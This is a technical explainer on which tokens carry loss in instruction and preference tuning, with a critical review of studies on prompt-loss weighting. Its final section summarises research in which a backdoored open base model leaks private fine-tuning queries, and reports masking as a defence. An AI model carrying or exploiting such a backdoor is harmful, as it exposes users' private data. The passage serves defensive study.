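# Which tokens should carry loss in instruction tuning and preference tuning

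## What does it mean for a token to carry loss?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer requests. They then fine-tune the same network on a much smaller set of examples. Instruction tuning uses instructions paired with good answers, and preference tuning uses pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better.

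Every stage of training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the training data. A token carries loss when the model's success at predicting it counts toward that number. The other tokens serve only as context. A training conversation contains much text that the finished model will never have to write, such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and padding at the end, so whoever trains the model has to choose which tokens carry loss.

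### Cross-entropy and the one-token shift

A token is the unit in which a model handles text: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, or a special marker with no counterpart in ordinary writing. At each position in a sequence the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the token that actually comes next, summed over the sequence. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training tool, gives a formula that amounts to

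$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T, \qquad c_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the loss on the token $y_t$ at position $t$, given all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

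An average loss can be converted back into a probability, which makes training logs easier to read. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 102*, written for its fine-tuning service Tinker, trains a 4-billion-parameter model on eight short conversations. Over fifteen steps, the average loss on the answers falls from 2.43 to 0.0009, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of an answer token rises from about 9% to 99.9%. By the end, the model has more or less memorised the eight answers.

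Masking adds one factor to each term:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_T c_T$$

The list of weights $w_t$ is the loss mask, with 1 for a token that carries loss and 0 for a masked one. Weights can also fall between 0 and 1. For example, a prompt loss weight multiplies the loss on prompt tokens by some fraction. Most implementations also divide the sum by some count of tokens, and the choice of count affects how much each token contributes to the loss.

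The network's output at position $t-1$ is its prediction of $y_t$. The model never predicts the first token, because no position precedes it, and the output at the last position has no token to match. Hugging Face's *Training a causal language model from scratch* handles this in two lines of code, which drop the first label and the last output and align the rest.

In a conversation, the shift means that the model predicts the first token of the response at the position of the prompt's last token. A loss mask applies to the token being predicted, not the token being read at that position. Thinking Machines' *Training and Sampling* shows this with a toy dataset that teaches a model Pig Latin. The prompt gives the English words "banana split" and ends with "Pig Latin:", and the response begins " anana-bay". In the table, the final colon is in the input column with a weight of 1, even though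 it belongs to the prompt, because the target at that position is " an", the first token of the response.

Libraries differ in whether the model or the developer's code shifts the labels. Models in Hugging Face's library do it internally, so the labels are a copy of the input. A user on the company's forum asked for clearer documentation of this in *Where does the Transformers do the target text shifting in causal LM?*, because a developer who also shifts by hand ends up with a gap of two tokens between output and label. Tinker leaves the shift to the developer's code, which must shift the weights along with the targets, as AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* explains.

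### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Chat-trained models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding them. A chat template is therefore needed to turn a list of messages into a single sequence. Each message has a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for what the person typed, and the assistant role for the model's replies.

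*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a chat template derived from OpenAI's ChatML format. Each message consists of a start marker, the role name, a line break, the text and an end-of-turn marker. Other templates use different markers, even when the models share a base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both built on the same Mistral model, but Mistral's template puts each user message between two instruction markers, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every message. According to Hugging Face, using the wrong markers makes a model perform drastically worse.

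When someone uses the finished model, the software always formats the conversation so far and appends an assistant header. The model then writes its reply, which ends when the model itself produces the end-of-turn marker. If the software omits the header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### One conversation, token by token

Suppose the system text is "Be brief", the user writes "Capital of France?" and the assistant replies "Paris." To keep the table short, assume the template uses one token for each role header and one for each end of turn. Two padding tokens at the end make the sequence as long as a longer one in the same batch, the group of sequences the hardware processes together.

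Response-only loss masks everything before the reply. Whole-sequence loss masks only the padding. The labels below follow Hugging Face's convention, in which each position holds a copy of its own token, or the number −100 if that token carries no loss. (Real labels are numerical IDs; words stand in for them here.)

| Position | Token | Label, response-only | Label, whole-sequence | Attention mask |
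|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system header | −100 | system header | 1 |
| 2 | Be | −100 | Be | 1 |
| 3 | brief | −100 | brief | 1 |
| 4 | end of turn | −100 | end of turn | 1 |
| 5 | user header | −100 | user header | 1 |
| 6 | Capital | −100 | Capital | 1 |
| 7 | of | −100 | of | 1 |
| 8 | France | −100 | France | 1 |
| 9 | ? | −100 | ? | 1 |
| 10 | end of turn | −100 | end of turn | 1 |
| 11 | assistant header | −100 | assistant header | 1 |
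| 12 | Paris | Paris | Paris | 1 |
| 13 | . | . | . | 1 |
| 14 | end of turn | end of turn | end of turn | 1 |
| 15 | padding | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 16 | padding | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The number −100 is only a marker, and it cannot be confused with a real token ID because those are never negative. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, which computes this loss, skips any target with that value by default. A skipped target adds zero to the sum and is left out of the count when the function averages. Thinking Machines store the same information as a separate list of ones and zeros.

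Under response-only loss, three tokens carry loss: "Paris", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, their losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which average 0.34. Under whole-sequence loss, thirteen tokens carry loss. The table shows fourteen labels in that column, but shifting the labels drops the first one. Three of the thirteen terms in the average come from the reply, and the other ten come from text the model will never have to write.

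If the developer's code shifts the targets but not the weights, the weights in the same table will be off by one position. The prediction of "Paris" gets the weight at position 11, which is zero, so the model isn't trained on the one word that answers the question. The weight at position 14 is applied to the prediction of the first padding token.

The last column shows the attention mask, which is often confused with the loss mask because both are called masks. Attention lets the network use information from other positions when computing at one position. Hugging Face's *Glossary* defines the attention mask as a list with 1 for tokens the model should attend to and 0 for padding. It controls which tokens the model can use as context, whereas the loss mask controls which tokens the model is trained to predict. Under response-only loss, prompt tokens have an attention mask value of 1 and a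 label of −100. Hiding the prompt with the attention mask instead would train the model to answer questions without access to them.

### Why a masked token is not inert

It is tempting to picture masked tokens as sitting outside the training process. They don't, and the chain rule shows why.

Start with what masking does remove. Just before the probabilities, the network outputs a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of item $v$, at the position that predicts $y_t$, is

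$$w_t\left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]\right)$$

With $w_t = 1$, a training step pushes up the logit of the actual next token and pushes down all the others. With $w_t = 0$, the whole expression is zero, so under response-only loss, position 7 does not train the model to expect "France" after "Capital of". According to PyTorch's manual, an ignored target "does not contribute to the input gradient", where "input" means the logits passed to the loss function, not the text given to the model.

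The other route stays open. Write $h_8^{(\ell)}$ for the network's internal state at position 8, "France", after layer $\ell$. To predict "Paris", the network at position 11 attends to earlier positions, and part of what it picks up there comes from $h_8^{(\ell)}$. The loss on "Paris" therefore depends on that state, and

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_8^{(\ell)}} = \sum_{t \ge 8} \left(\frac{\partial h_t^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial h_8^{(\ell)}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell+1)}}$$

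is in general not zero. From there the gradient runs further back, into the weights that processed "France" and into the stored vector for the word itself. Only the state after the very last layer at position 8 gets nothing, since it feeds no prediction except the masked one. At position 11 even the last layer gets gradient, because that position predicts "Paris".

So response-only training changes how a model processes prompts, in whatever direction makes the responses more likely. The model's ability to predict user text may improve or worsen as a side effect, because it uses the same weights to predict both user text and responses, and masking removes the loss on user text without holding that ability fixed. Padding receives no gradient from its own loss, because its labels are −100, and none through attention, because no real token attends to it.

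### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual method of instruction tuning, trains a model to predict the tokens of example conversations, with the cross-entropy above. Lambert stresses that the loss function is the same as in pretraining, and that only the data and the mask differ. The code that accompanies the book trains a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on human-written examples with the prompts masked. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops. The model can evidently learn the format of a conversation without being scored on the user's half, but there is no unmasked run to compare it with, so we can't tell whether masking helped.

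A reward model gives a response a single score. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its next-token output with a small layer that yields one number, then train it on pairs in which a person or another AI has preferred one response to the other. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

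The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. In the standard design Lambert describes, the model computes its score from the internal state at the last token that isn't padding. No token is a prediction target. The loss is applied only at that last position, and every earlier token receives gradient only through attention.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but trains the language model on them directly, with no separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before the training began. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gives a standard loss equivalent to

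$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. Each $\Delta$ is a log-ratio, which measures how much likelier the response has become since the start. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model near the reference. If training starts from that copy, both log-ratios begin at zero and the loss at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and it falls as the gap between chosen and rejected widens. Carrying loss has a second meaning in this setting, since the tokens of a rejected response carry it too and the gradient works to make that response less likely.

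### The usual argument for masking the prompt

Practitioners mostly mask the prompt in SFT because the model's job is to respond. Lambert writes that the point is for the model to learn to predict responses and not user queries, and AgentScope gives the same reason.

A model fine-tuned with a chat template learns to write user text after a user header, and in ordinary use the software asks it to write only after an assistant header. Training on prompts should therefore not make it follow a question with another question, as a base model may do when asked for the capital of France. Instruction tuning is meant to remove that habit, which gives some appeal to the argument that a chatbot's job is to respond, so only its responses should carry loss. But if training on prompts does harm, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by pulling the shared weights away from what the responses need, or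 by letting long prompts outweigh short responses in the loss. Training on prompts might also help, since base models learn language by predicting every token. Finding out which loss produces better responses requires training the same model both ways.

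## Does training on the prompt make a better model?

Several studies have trained the same models with and without loss on the prompt, and their results only partly agree. Two studies from 2024 found that loss on the prompt helps mainly when responses are short or training examples are few. A larger study from 2025 reported gains for every model and dataset tested, but its method of choosing the best settings would produce gains even if the loss weights made no difference.

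### How much of the loss goes to the prompt

Whole-sequence loss gives every token the same weight, so the split between prompt and response depends on how long each one is. The generation ratio, $R$, is the response length divided by the prompt length. If prompt tokens carry a weight $w$ and response tokens a weight of 1, the response's share of the total token weight is

$$\frac{R}{R+w}$$

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested a range of $w$ values on three versions of Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. AlpacaData is the original, and AlpacaDataCleaned corrects many of its errors and has much longer responses. The researchers built AlpacaDataShort to have long prompts and short responses.

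| Dataset | Prompt tokens (mean) | Response tokens (mean) | Generation ratio | Response share, $w=0.01$ | Response share, $w=0.24$ | Response share, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaDataCleaned | 20.6 | 162.7 | 7.83 | 99.9% | 97% | 89% |
| AlpacaData | 19.7 | 64.5 | 3.27 | 99.7% | 93% | 77% |
| AlpacaDataShort | 179.3 | 14.6 | 0.08 | 89% | 25% | 7.5% |

AlpacaDataShort has about 179 prompt tokens and 15 response tokens per example, so if the loss covers the whole sequence, the response gets roughly 7.5% of the token weight. In AlpacaDataCleaned the response gets 89%, so masking the prompt changes rather little. Token counts are a crude measure, since a token that the model already predicts well has a small gradient whatever its weight. Still, the best masking choice probably differs between the two datasets.

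### The setting that OpenAI withdrew

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a parameter called prompt_loss_weight, with a default of 0.01. OpenAI said it "can add a stabilizing effect to training when completions are short", and suggested lowering it when prompts are extremely long. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no study behind this advice and no stated reason for the parameter's removal. Among the few users who had reported on the setting, the Self-Instruct project did best with a weight of 0, while another group, working with Elsevier texts, preferred 0.5 over 0.1.

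They fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B on each of the three datasets with ten prompt loss weights from 0 to 1, most of them close to 0. They scored the resulting sixty models on thirteen benchmarks: four multiple-choice tests, seven short-answer tests (six of them translation), and two tests, AlpacaEval and PandaLM, in which another language model judges longer answers.

For AlpacaData and AlpacaDataCleaned they found no significant relationship between the weight and the scores. For AlpacaDataShort they found an inverted U, which they fitted with

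$$\text{score} = 0.781 - 4.284\,(w^{0.301} - 0.652)^2$$

This peaks at $w \approx 0.24$, where the response has a quarter of the token weight.

I would not read much into the figure of 0.24 itself, and neither should anyone choosing a weight.

The four benchmarks that showed the inverted U most clearly (ARC Challenge, PIQA, WinoGrande and the short-answer form of TruthfulQA) peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1. AlpacaEval, PandaLM and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA kept improving until the weight was close to 1. The peak at 0.24 lies between the two groups and is not the best weight for either. It also depends on how the researchers combined the scores. They rescaled each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, so a change of under two percentage points on a multiple-choice test counts as much as one of about twenty points on AlpacaEval. A more reliable result is that full masking almost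 always gave the worst score on these seven benchmarks. The translation scores were too noisy to show a pattern.

OpenAI's explanation, that prompt loss stabilises training, did not fit the results well. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured how much the training loss varied within windows of five steps. The loss became less stable as the prompt-loss weight rose just above zero, and was most stable at a weight of 1. Yet several benchmark scores peaked in the unstable range and declined towards 1. Two other effects fit the scores better: small non-zero weights kept the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, and large weights reduced memorisation. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the models 10,000 prompts from the training set and compared the answers with the training responses using BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 100. The score was near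 80 up to a weight of about 0.1, meaning that the models had memorised most of the responses, and fell at higher weights.

Answers on AlpacaEval also tended to get longer as the weight rose, which matters because judge models favour long answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko argue that length can't explain the whole gain, since the scores rose more steadily than the lengths and their judge, Mixtral, favours long answers less than the default judge does.

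A bigger problem is that AlpacaDataShort gets its short responses by reversing every example whose response was longer than its prompt, so the model reads the original answer and has to predict the instruction. In one example, the prompt contains a short passage about the South Korean presidency and the target response is "Who is the President of South Korea?" Most of the prompt text in AlpacaDataShort therefore consists of original answers. Loss on the prompt trains the model to write the kind of text AlpacaEval tests, while masking the prompt trains it to write brief questions. This makes a twenty-point gain on long answers less impressive, and the gain may not carry over to data whose prompts are ordinary user requests.

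Their follow-up runs suggest the same thing. They added LLaMA 3 8B and two more datasets, UltraFeedback and Dolly, with generation ratios of 1.77 and 0.83. With these datasets in their original form, scores tended weakly to rise with the prompt loss weight. The inverted U came back only after the researchers reversed examples in the same way, which lowered the ratios to 0.18 and 0.16.

They also compared prompt loss with four standard ways of limiting overfitting, including weight decay and dropout. Prompt loss had the best rescaled scores, with 0.894 on LLaMA 2 compared with 0.837 for the runner-up. But on a plain average of the benchmarks, all five methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on that model. All the runs used a single random seed because results had varied little in early experiments.

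### Instruction Modelling

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, worked with existing datasets and didn't need to turn any examples round. Their method, Instruction Modelling, puts full loss on the text of both prompt and response and leaves out the template tokens, such as role markers. If $T$ is the set of template tokens and $c_t$ the loss on token $y_t$, it is

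$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[y_t \notin T]\; c_t$$

This differs from whole-sequence loss only in excluding those markers. In the conversation about the capital of France, the words "Capital of France?" would carry loss but the user header would not.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and seven datasets. The table gives the mean score on 18 conventional language tasks and the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Each pair of figures lists response-only loss first and Instruction Modelling second.

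| Dataset | Examples | Generation ratio | Mean of 18 tasks | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 0.04 | 47.18 → 47.84 | 4.42 → 9.78 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 0.17 | 48.21 → 48.70 | 5.12 → 10.10 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 0.31 | 48.28 → 49.15 | 36.20 → 44.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 1.55 | 46.58 → 48.95 | 13.42 → 15.11 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 1.76 | 45.29 → 47.47 | 16.29 → 19.52 |
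| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 3.37 | 45.54 → 48.00 | 21.54 → 30.77 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 10.61 | 48.79 → 49.60 | 33.06 → 32.94 |

Shi and colleagues highlight a gain of over 100%, which comes from Less MMLU Chat, where the average response is eight tokens long. Training on such short responses produces a poor chat model, and even after the gain its win rate is only 9.78%. LIMA has a thirteenth as many examples and much longer responses, and training on it gives a win rate of about 33% whether or not the prompt carries loss. LIMA's generation ratio is 10.6, so the response keeps 91% of the token weight even when the whole prompt carries loss, and one would expect the choice of loss to make little difference.

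Shi and colleagues conclude that prompt loss helps most when prompts are long and responses short. That is roughly right for relative gains on AlpacaEval, but the largest gain in the table in percentage points is for Alpagasus Dolly 9k, whose responses are more than three times as long as its prompts. On the 18 conventional tasks, the pattern is closer to the reverse, with gains of more than two points for the three Alpagasus datasets and less than one for the three datasets with short responses. Llama-2-7B scored 49.32 on those tasks before any fine-tuning, and only one model in the table scores higher, so most of the improvement there is a smaller drop from the original score.

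The number of examples also seems to matter. Shi and colleagues drew subsets of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from Tülu V2, a large collection, and kept the generation ratio near 0.1. The gain on AlpacaEval was larger for smaller subsets. They attribute both patterns to overfitting, since a model can quickly memorise a small set of short responses.

"Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions" gives some direct evidence that training on the prompt reduces overfitting. On LIMA's own responses, the model trained with prompt loss had a higher mean loss than the model trained only on responses (1.45 against 1.37). On responses from Tülu V2, which neither model had trained on, it had a lower mean loss (1.17 against 1.32, or about 31% probability per token against 27%). On all seven datasets, prompt loss also made answers to training prompts overlap less with the training responses, although the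 drop in BLEU was often small (72.4 to 69.2 for Less MMLU Chat).

That dataset gives the clearest evidence of reduced overfitting, yet the model trained on it did not score higher on AlpacaEval. Evidently, a model can get better at predicting unseen responses without writing answers that a judge prefers.

Response length doesn't explain these gains. Across the Tülu V2 subsets, models trained with the two losses gave answers of similar length, and those trained with Instruction Modelling still won more comparisons. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, by contrast, saw answers get longer, perhaps because their prompts contained so many long answers for the model to imitate.

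Other remedies for overfitting gave mixed results. NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's input vectors during training, did slightly better than Instruction Modelling on Alpagasus Dolly 9k (31.61% against 30.77%), and combining the two reached 38.28%. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions was less useful. At full strength on LIMA, it preserved the conventional scores but cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the test, from 2.58% to 0.06%. At a tenth or a hundredth of that strength, it changed little.

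Most of the datasets in the table are subsets that earlier researchers selected for quality, and prompt loss helped less without that selection. Shi and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons on random samples of the same size from the same sources. The average gain on the 18 tasks fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, mostly because response-only training did better on the random data. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank in three of the four cases. Prompt loss still scored higher in every comparison, but a second random seed might change the margins.

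### Weighted Instruction Tuning

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weight on the response as well. Weighted Instruction Tuning uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WIT}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\lambda_p \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{prompt}} c_t + \lambda_r \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} c_t\Big)$$

where $N$ counts the tokens whose weight isn't zero. Response-only loss is the case $\lambda_p = 0$, $\lambda_r = 1$. Each weight could take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Without the useless case in which both are zero, that leaves 35 settings. Five models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets bring the total to 525 fine-tuned models, one for each combination.

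The score averages five benchmarks. MMLU and BBH test knowledge and reasoning, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench test conversation, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. For all fifteen pairs of model and dataset, the best of the 35 settings beat response-only loss, by 6.55% on average. These gains are relative, so a 6.55% gain on a score of 45 is about three points.

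| Model | Tülu-v2 | Alpaca-Cleaned | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.5% | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.9% | 13.8% | 11.1% |

For Gemma on Alpaca-Cleaned, Chatterjee and colleagues report a gain of 1.04%, but their scores of 48.85 and 50.87 give a gain of 4.1%. Six large gains raise the average considerably, and the median is 2.6%.

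### How much of that gain is selection?

Each percentage in the table compares one response-only run with the best of 35 runs, selected on the same benchmarks used to measure its gain. Fine-tuning runs vary by chance. If the weights had no effect and the scores scattered around a common mean with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 35 independent runs would still lie about one point above the mean. On a score of 45, that is a gain of a little over 2%, close to the median in the table.

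The finding that response-only loss was "never the optimal choice" is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason. Response-only loss is one of 35 settings, so even if all of them were equally good, it would have about a 65% chance of not coming first in any of the fifteen comparisons.

Some of the other counts even favour masking. Chatterjee and colleagues compared 35 settings, five of which mask the prompt, across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. A masking setting did best in 32 combinations, about three times as many as expected if every setting were equally likely to do best. They report that the best prompt weight was above zero in the other 43, and take this as a strong sign that ignoring the prompt is a mistake, but chance alone would give about 64.

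There is a further difficulty with those five settings. When $\lambda_p = 0$, the formula reduces to $\lambda_r$ times the ordinary response-only loss, so they differ only in scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes AdamW as the default optimiser in post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. AdamW moves each parameter in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

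where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Multiplying the loss by $k$ multiplies $m$ by $k$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $k$ as well, so the factor cancels. Its weight decay is a separate step that doesn't depend on the loss. Assuming that Chatterjee and colleagues used AdamW, a response weight of 0.4 with a masked prompt should give nearly the same model as a weight of 1, unless a cap on gradient size intervenes.

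The best setting for Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2 has a prompt weight of zero, which makes it the same objective as response-only loss at a different scale. Its 1.6% gain over response-only loss therefore probably comes almost entirely from noise and from picking the best setting. Five of the other fourteen gains are smaller than 1.6%.

Under AdamW, only the ratio of the two weights should matter. Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 give whole-sequence loss, just as 1 and 1 do. So the 35 settings reduce to 21 distinct objectives, and the advice to use a "moderate-to-high" response weight is unclear without the matching prompt weight.

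Noise of half a point can't explain the gains above 10%, which include all three results for Llama-3-8B. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on Alpaca-Cleaned, where the average score rose from 53.24 to 64.02 with prompt tokens weighted at 0.6 and response tokens at 0.4. Either prompt loss helps there, or the response-only run went badly. Repeating both settings with a few more seeds would show which. It would also help to choose the weights on one set of benchmarks and report the gain on another.

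Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect from training on the prompt with LLaMA 1 and 2 on the cleaned Alpaca data, which gives some reason for caution. The studies used different base models, benchmarks and training settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

The case for prompt loss looks strongest on IFEval. In nine of fifteen model-dataset pairs, the highest IFEval score came with a response weight below 0.4. Chance would give about five, since only 11 of the 35 settings have a response weight that low. Learning to predict instructions could plausibly help a model follow them, but IFEval is one of five benchmarks, and the conversational tests favoured higher response weights.

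Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much a model's output probabilities shift when a prompt is reworded or misspelt without changing its meaning. These shifts were consistently smaller at lower response weights. Response-only models were often more sensitive than their base models, so part of the difference may reflect how far training moved the model. The benchmark gains persisted after further training with DPO, again with the best setting picked from 35.

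### Do longer responses call for more prompt loss, or less?

Chatterjee and colleagues looked for features of the training data that predict the best prompt weight. The best weight had a correlation of 0.50 with the generation ratio, meaning that datasets with relatively long responses tended to do better with higher prompt weights. Both 2024 studies suggest the opposite, that prompt loss matters most when responses are short.

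The correlation is a rank correlation across three datasets, so it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random ordering of the datasets would give 0.5 or more half the time. The average best prompt weights were 0.20 for Tülu-v2, 0.36 for Alpaca-Cleaned and 0.35 for LIMA, so there is hardly any difference between the last two to explain.

None of the three datasets has short responses on average, either. The length counts in the 2024 studies give generation ratios of about 1.7 for Tülu-v2, 7.8 for Alpaca-Cleaned and 10.6 for LIMA. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the kind of data where the earlier studies found their largest effects.

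Both findings could be true, because the best weight per token and the benefit of using it are different quantities. Longer prompts need a smaller weight on each token to reach the same share of the loss. For example, to give the prompt a fifth of the total token weight, $w$ would have to be 0.02 on AlpacaDataShort and about 2 on AlpacaDataCleaned. It might therefore be better to tune the prompt's share than the weight itself.

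### Training on prompts alone

Chatterjee and colleagues' grid includes five settings with a response weight of zero, so these models never receive a loss on a response. Training only on the prompts in Tülu-v2 still improved on the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the smaller Alpaca-Cleaned and LIMA datasets, the improvement appeared mainly on IFEval.

The most likely explanation is that a pretrained model can already do much of what these benchmarks test, and that training on many instructions in a chat format is enough to bring out some of that ability. Other researchers have found that models trained only on responses, without any instructions, also begin to follow instructions. Tülu-v2 is a varied collection of 326,000 examples, of which this experiment used 150,000, so the prompts themselves contain a lot of useful text.

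The exception, AlpacaEval, judges whole answers to open-ended requests, and the prompt-only models had no examples of good answers to learn from. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that developers could use large collections of prompts that nobody has written responses for. That seems plausible as a supplement to training on responses, but these results don't support it as a substitute.

### Later tests and current practice

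*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues, 2025) is a partial replication in languages with little training data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic maths problems in nine African languages, with and without loss on the prompts. They tested both models on 250 school maths questions in each of seven languages.

| Test language | Loss on prompts | Prompts masked |
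|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6% | 19.6% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Hausa | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Swahili | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Zulu | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| English | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| French | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Average | 39.4% | 38.7% |

Masking gave higher accuracy in four of the seven languages, although Ogundepo and colleagues conclude that it hurts. With 250 questions, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about three points, and most of the differences are no larger than that. Only the six-point gap in Yoruba stands out, and it comes from one run with masking and one without. They suggest that the extra loss helps the model understand the languages, which is reasonable, since a maths problem in Yoruba is also a sample of Yoruba, which the model has seldom seen.

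Developers have mostly continued to mask prompts. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, part of its training recipe for Nemotron 3 Super, gives assistant tokens a weight of 1 and system and user tokens a weight of 0. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same choice for user instructions, and *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between fictional personas, uses a masked loss for all its main models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the standard argument for masking, that loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can make a model memorise prompts. The 2024 experiments measured memorisation of responses, which prompt loss reduced, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about memorising prompts.

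*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one exception, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, whereas most language models predict the next one. Earlier models of this type hid only response tokens during fine-tuning. The new one also has to recover hidden prompt tokens, over a fine-tuning corpus of about 25 billion tokens. The developers changed other parts of the design at the same time, so we can't tell from the model's overall performance whether predicting the prompt helped.

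The largest model in these comparisons is Llama-2-13B, for which Shi and colleagues again found that prompt loss helped. If the benefit comes from reduced overfitting, it could shrink in larger models that need less fine-tuning, or grow in models that memorise short responses more quickly. The experiments so far don't show which.

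## What else does a model learn when user and system text carry loss?

Loss on the prompt also trains the model to write prompts. Few developers want this ability in an assistant, and the benchmarks in these comparisons don't test it because they score only the model's answers. It matters most when the prompts are private, because a model that has learned to write questions like its users' may reproduce real prompts from its training data.

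### Recovering private questions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives memorised prompts as a reason for masking but doesn't test the claim. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it with an attack in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. In the attack, a company fine-tunes an openly released model on private data and puts the result online. The attacker, who released the original model, has planted a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that makes the fine-tuned model output its training queries (the users' messages). To extract them, the attacker only needs to send the fine-tuned model messages and read its replies.

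The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word when the attacker knew nothing about the private data. An attacker who already knew how the queries began could recover 94.9% of them from a 32-billion-parameter model. Both figures count a query as recovered if it appears anywhere in a very large number of outputs, so the attacker would still have to sort real queries from invented ones. Larger models generally leaked more. Leakage also grew with more passes through the private data, levelling off after seven or eight.

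The main experiments all put loss on the queries, which was the default in the training library that Zhang and colleagues used. An appendix repeats one of them, on Qwen2.5-7B and a general instruction dataset called Dolly, with the queries masked. The score for each output is

$$\frac{2|p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

where $|r|$ is the length of the output, $|x|$ the length of the closest training query, and $|p|$ the length of the opening they share.

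| Base model | Private queries | Mean score | Best of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With backdoor | Carry loss | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| With backdoor | Masked | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| No backdoor | Carry loss | 13.4% | 27.4% |

Masking brought the scores below those of a model with no backdoor. The remaining scores may be mostly due to chance, since an output scores above zero even if it only starts with the same few words as a real query.

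Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tried is satisfactory. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, stopped the leak but cut accuracy on a maths test from 14% to below 5%. But masking the queries, which appears in their appendix, is a much better defence. The company chooses the loss mask, and if its responses are long, masking the queries probably reduces answer quality only slightly.

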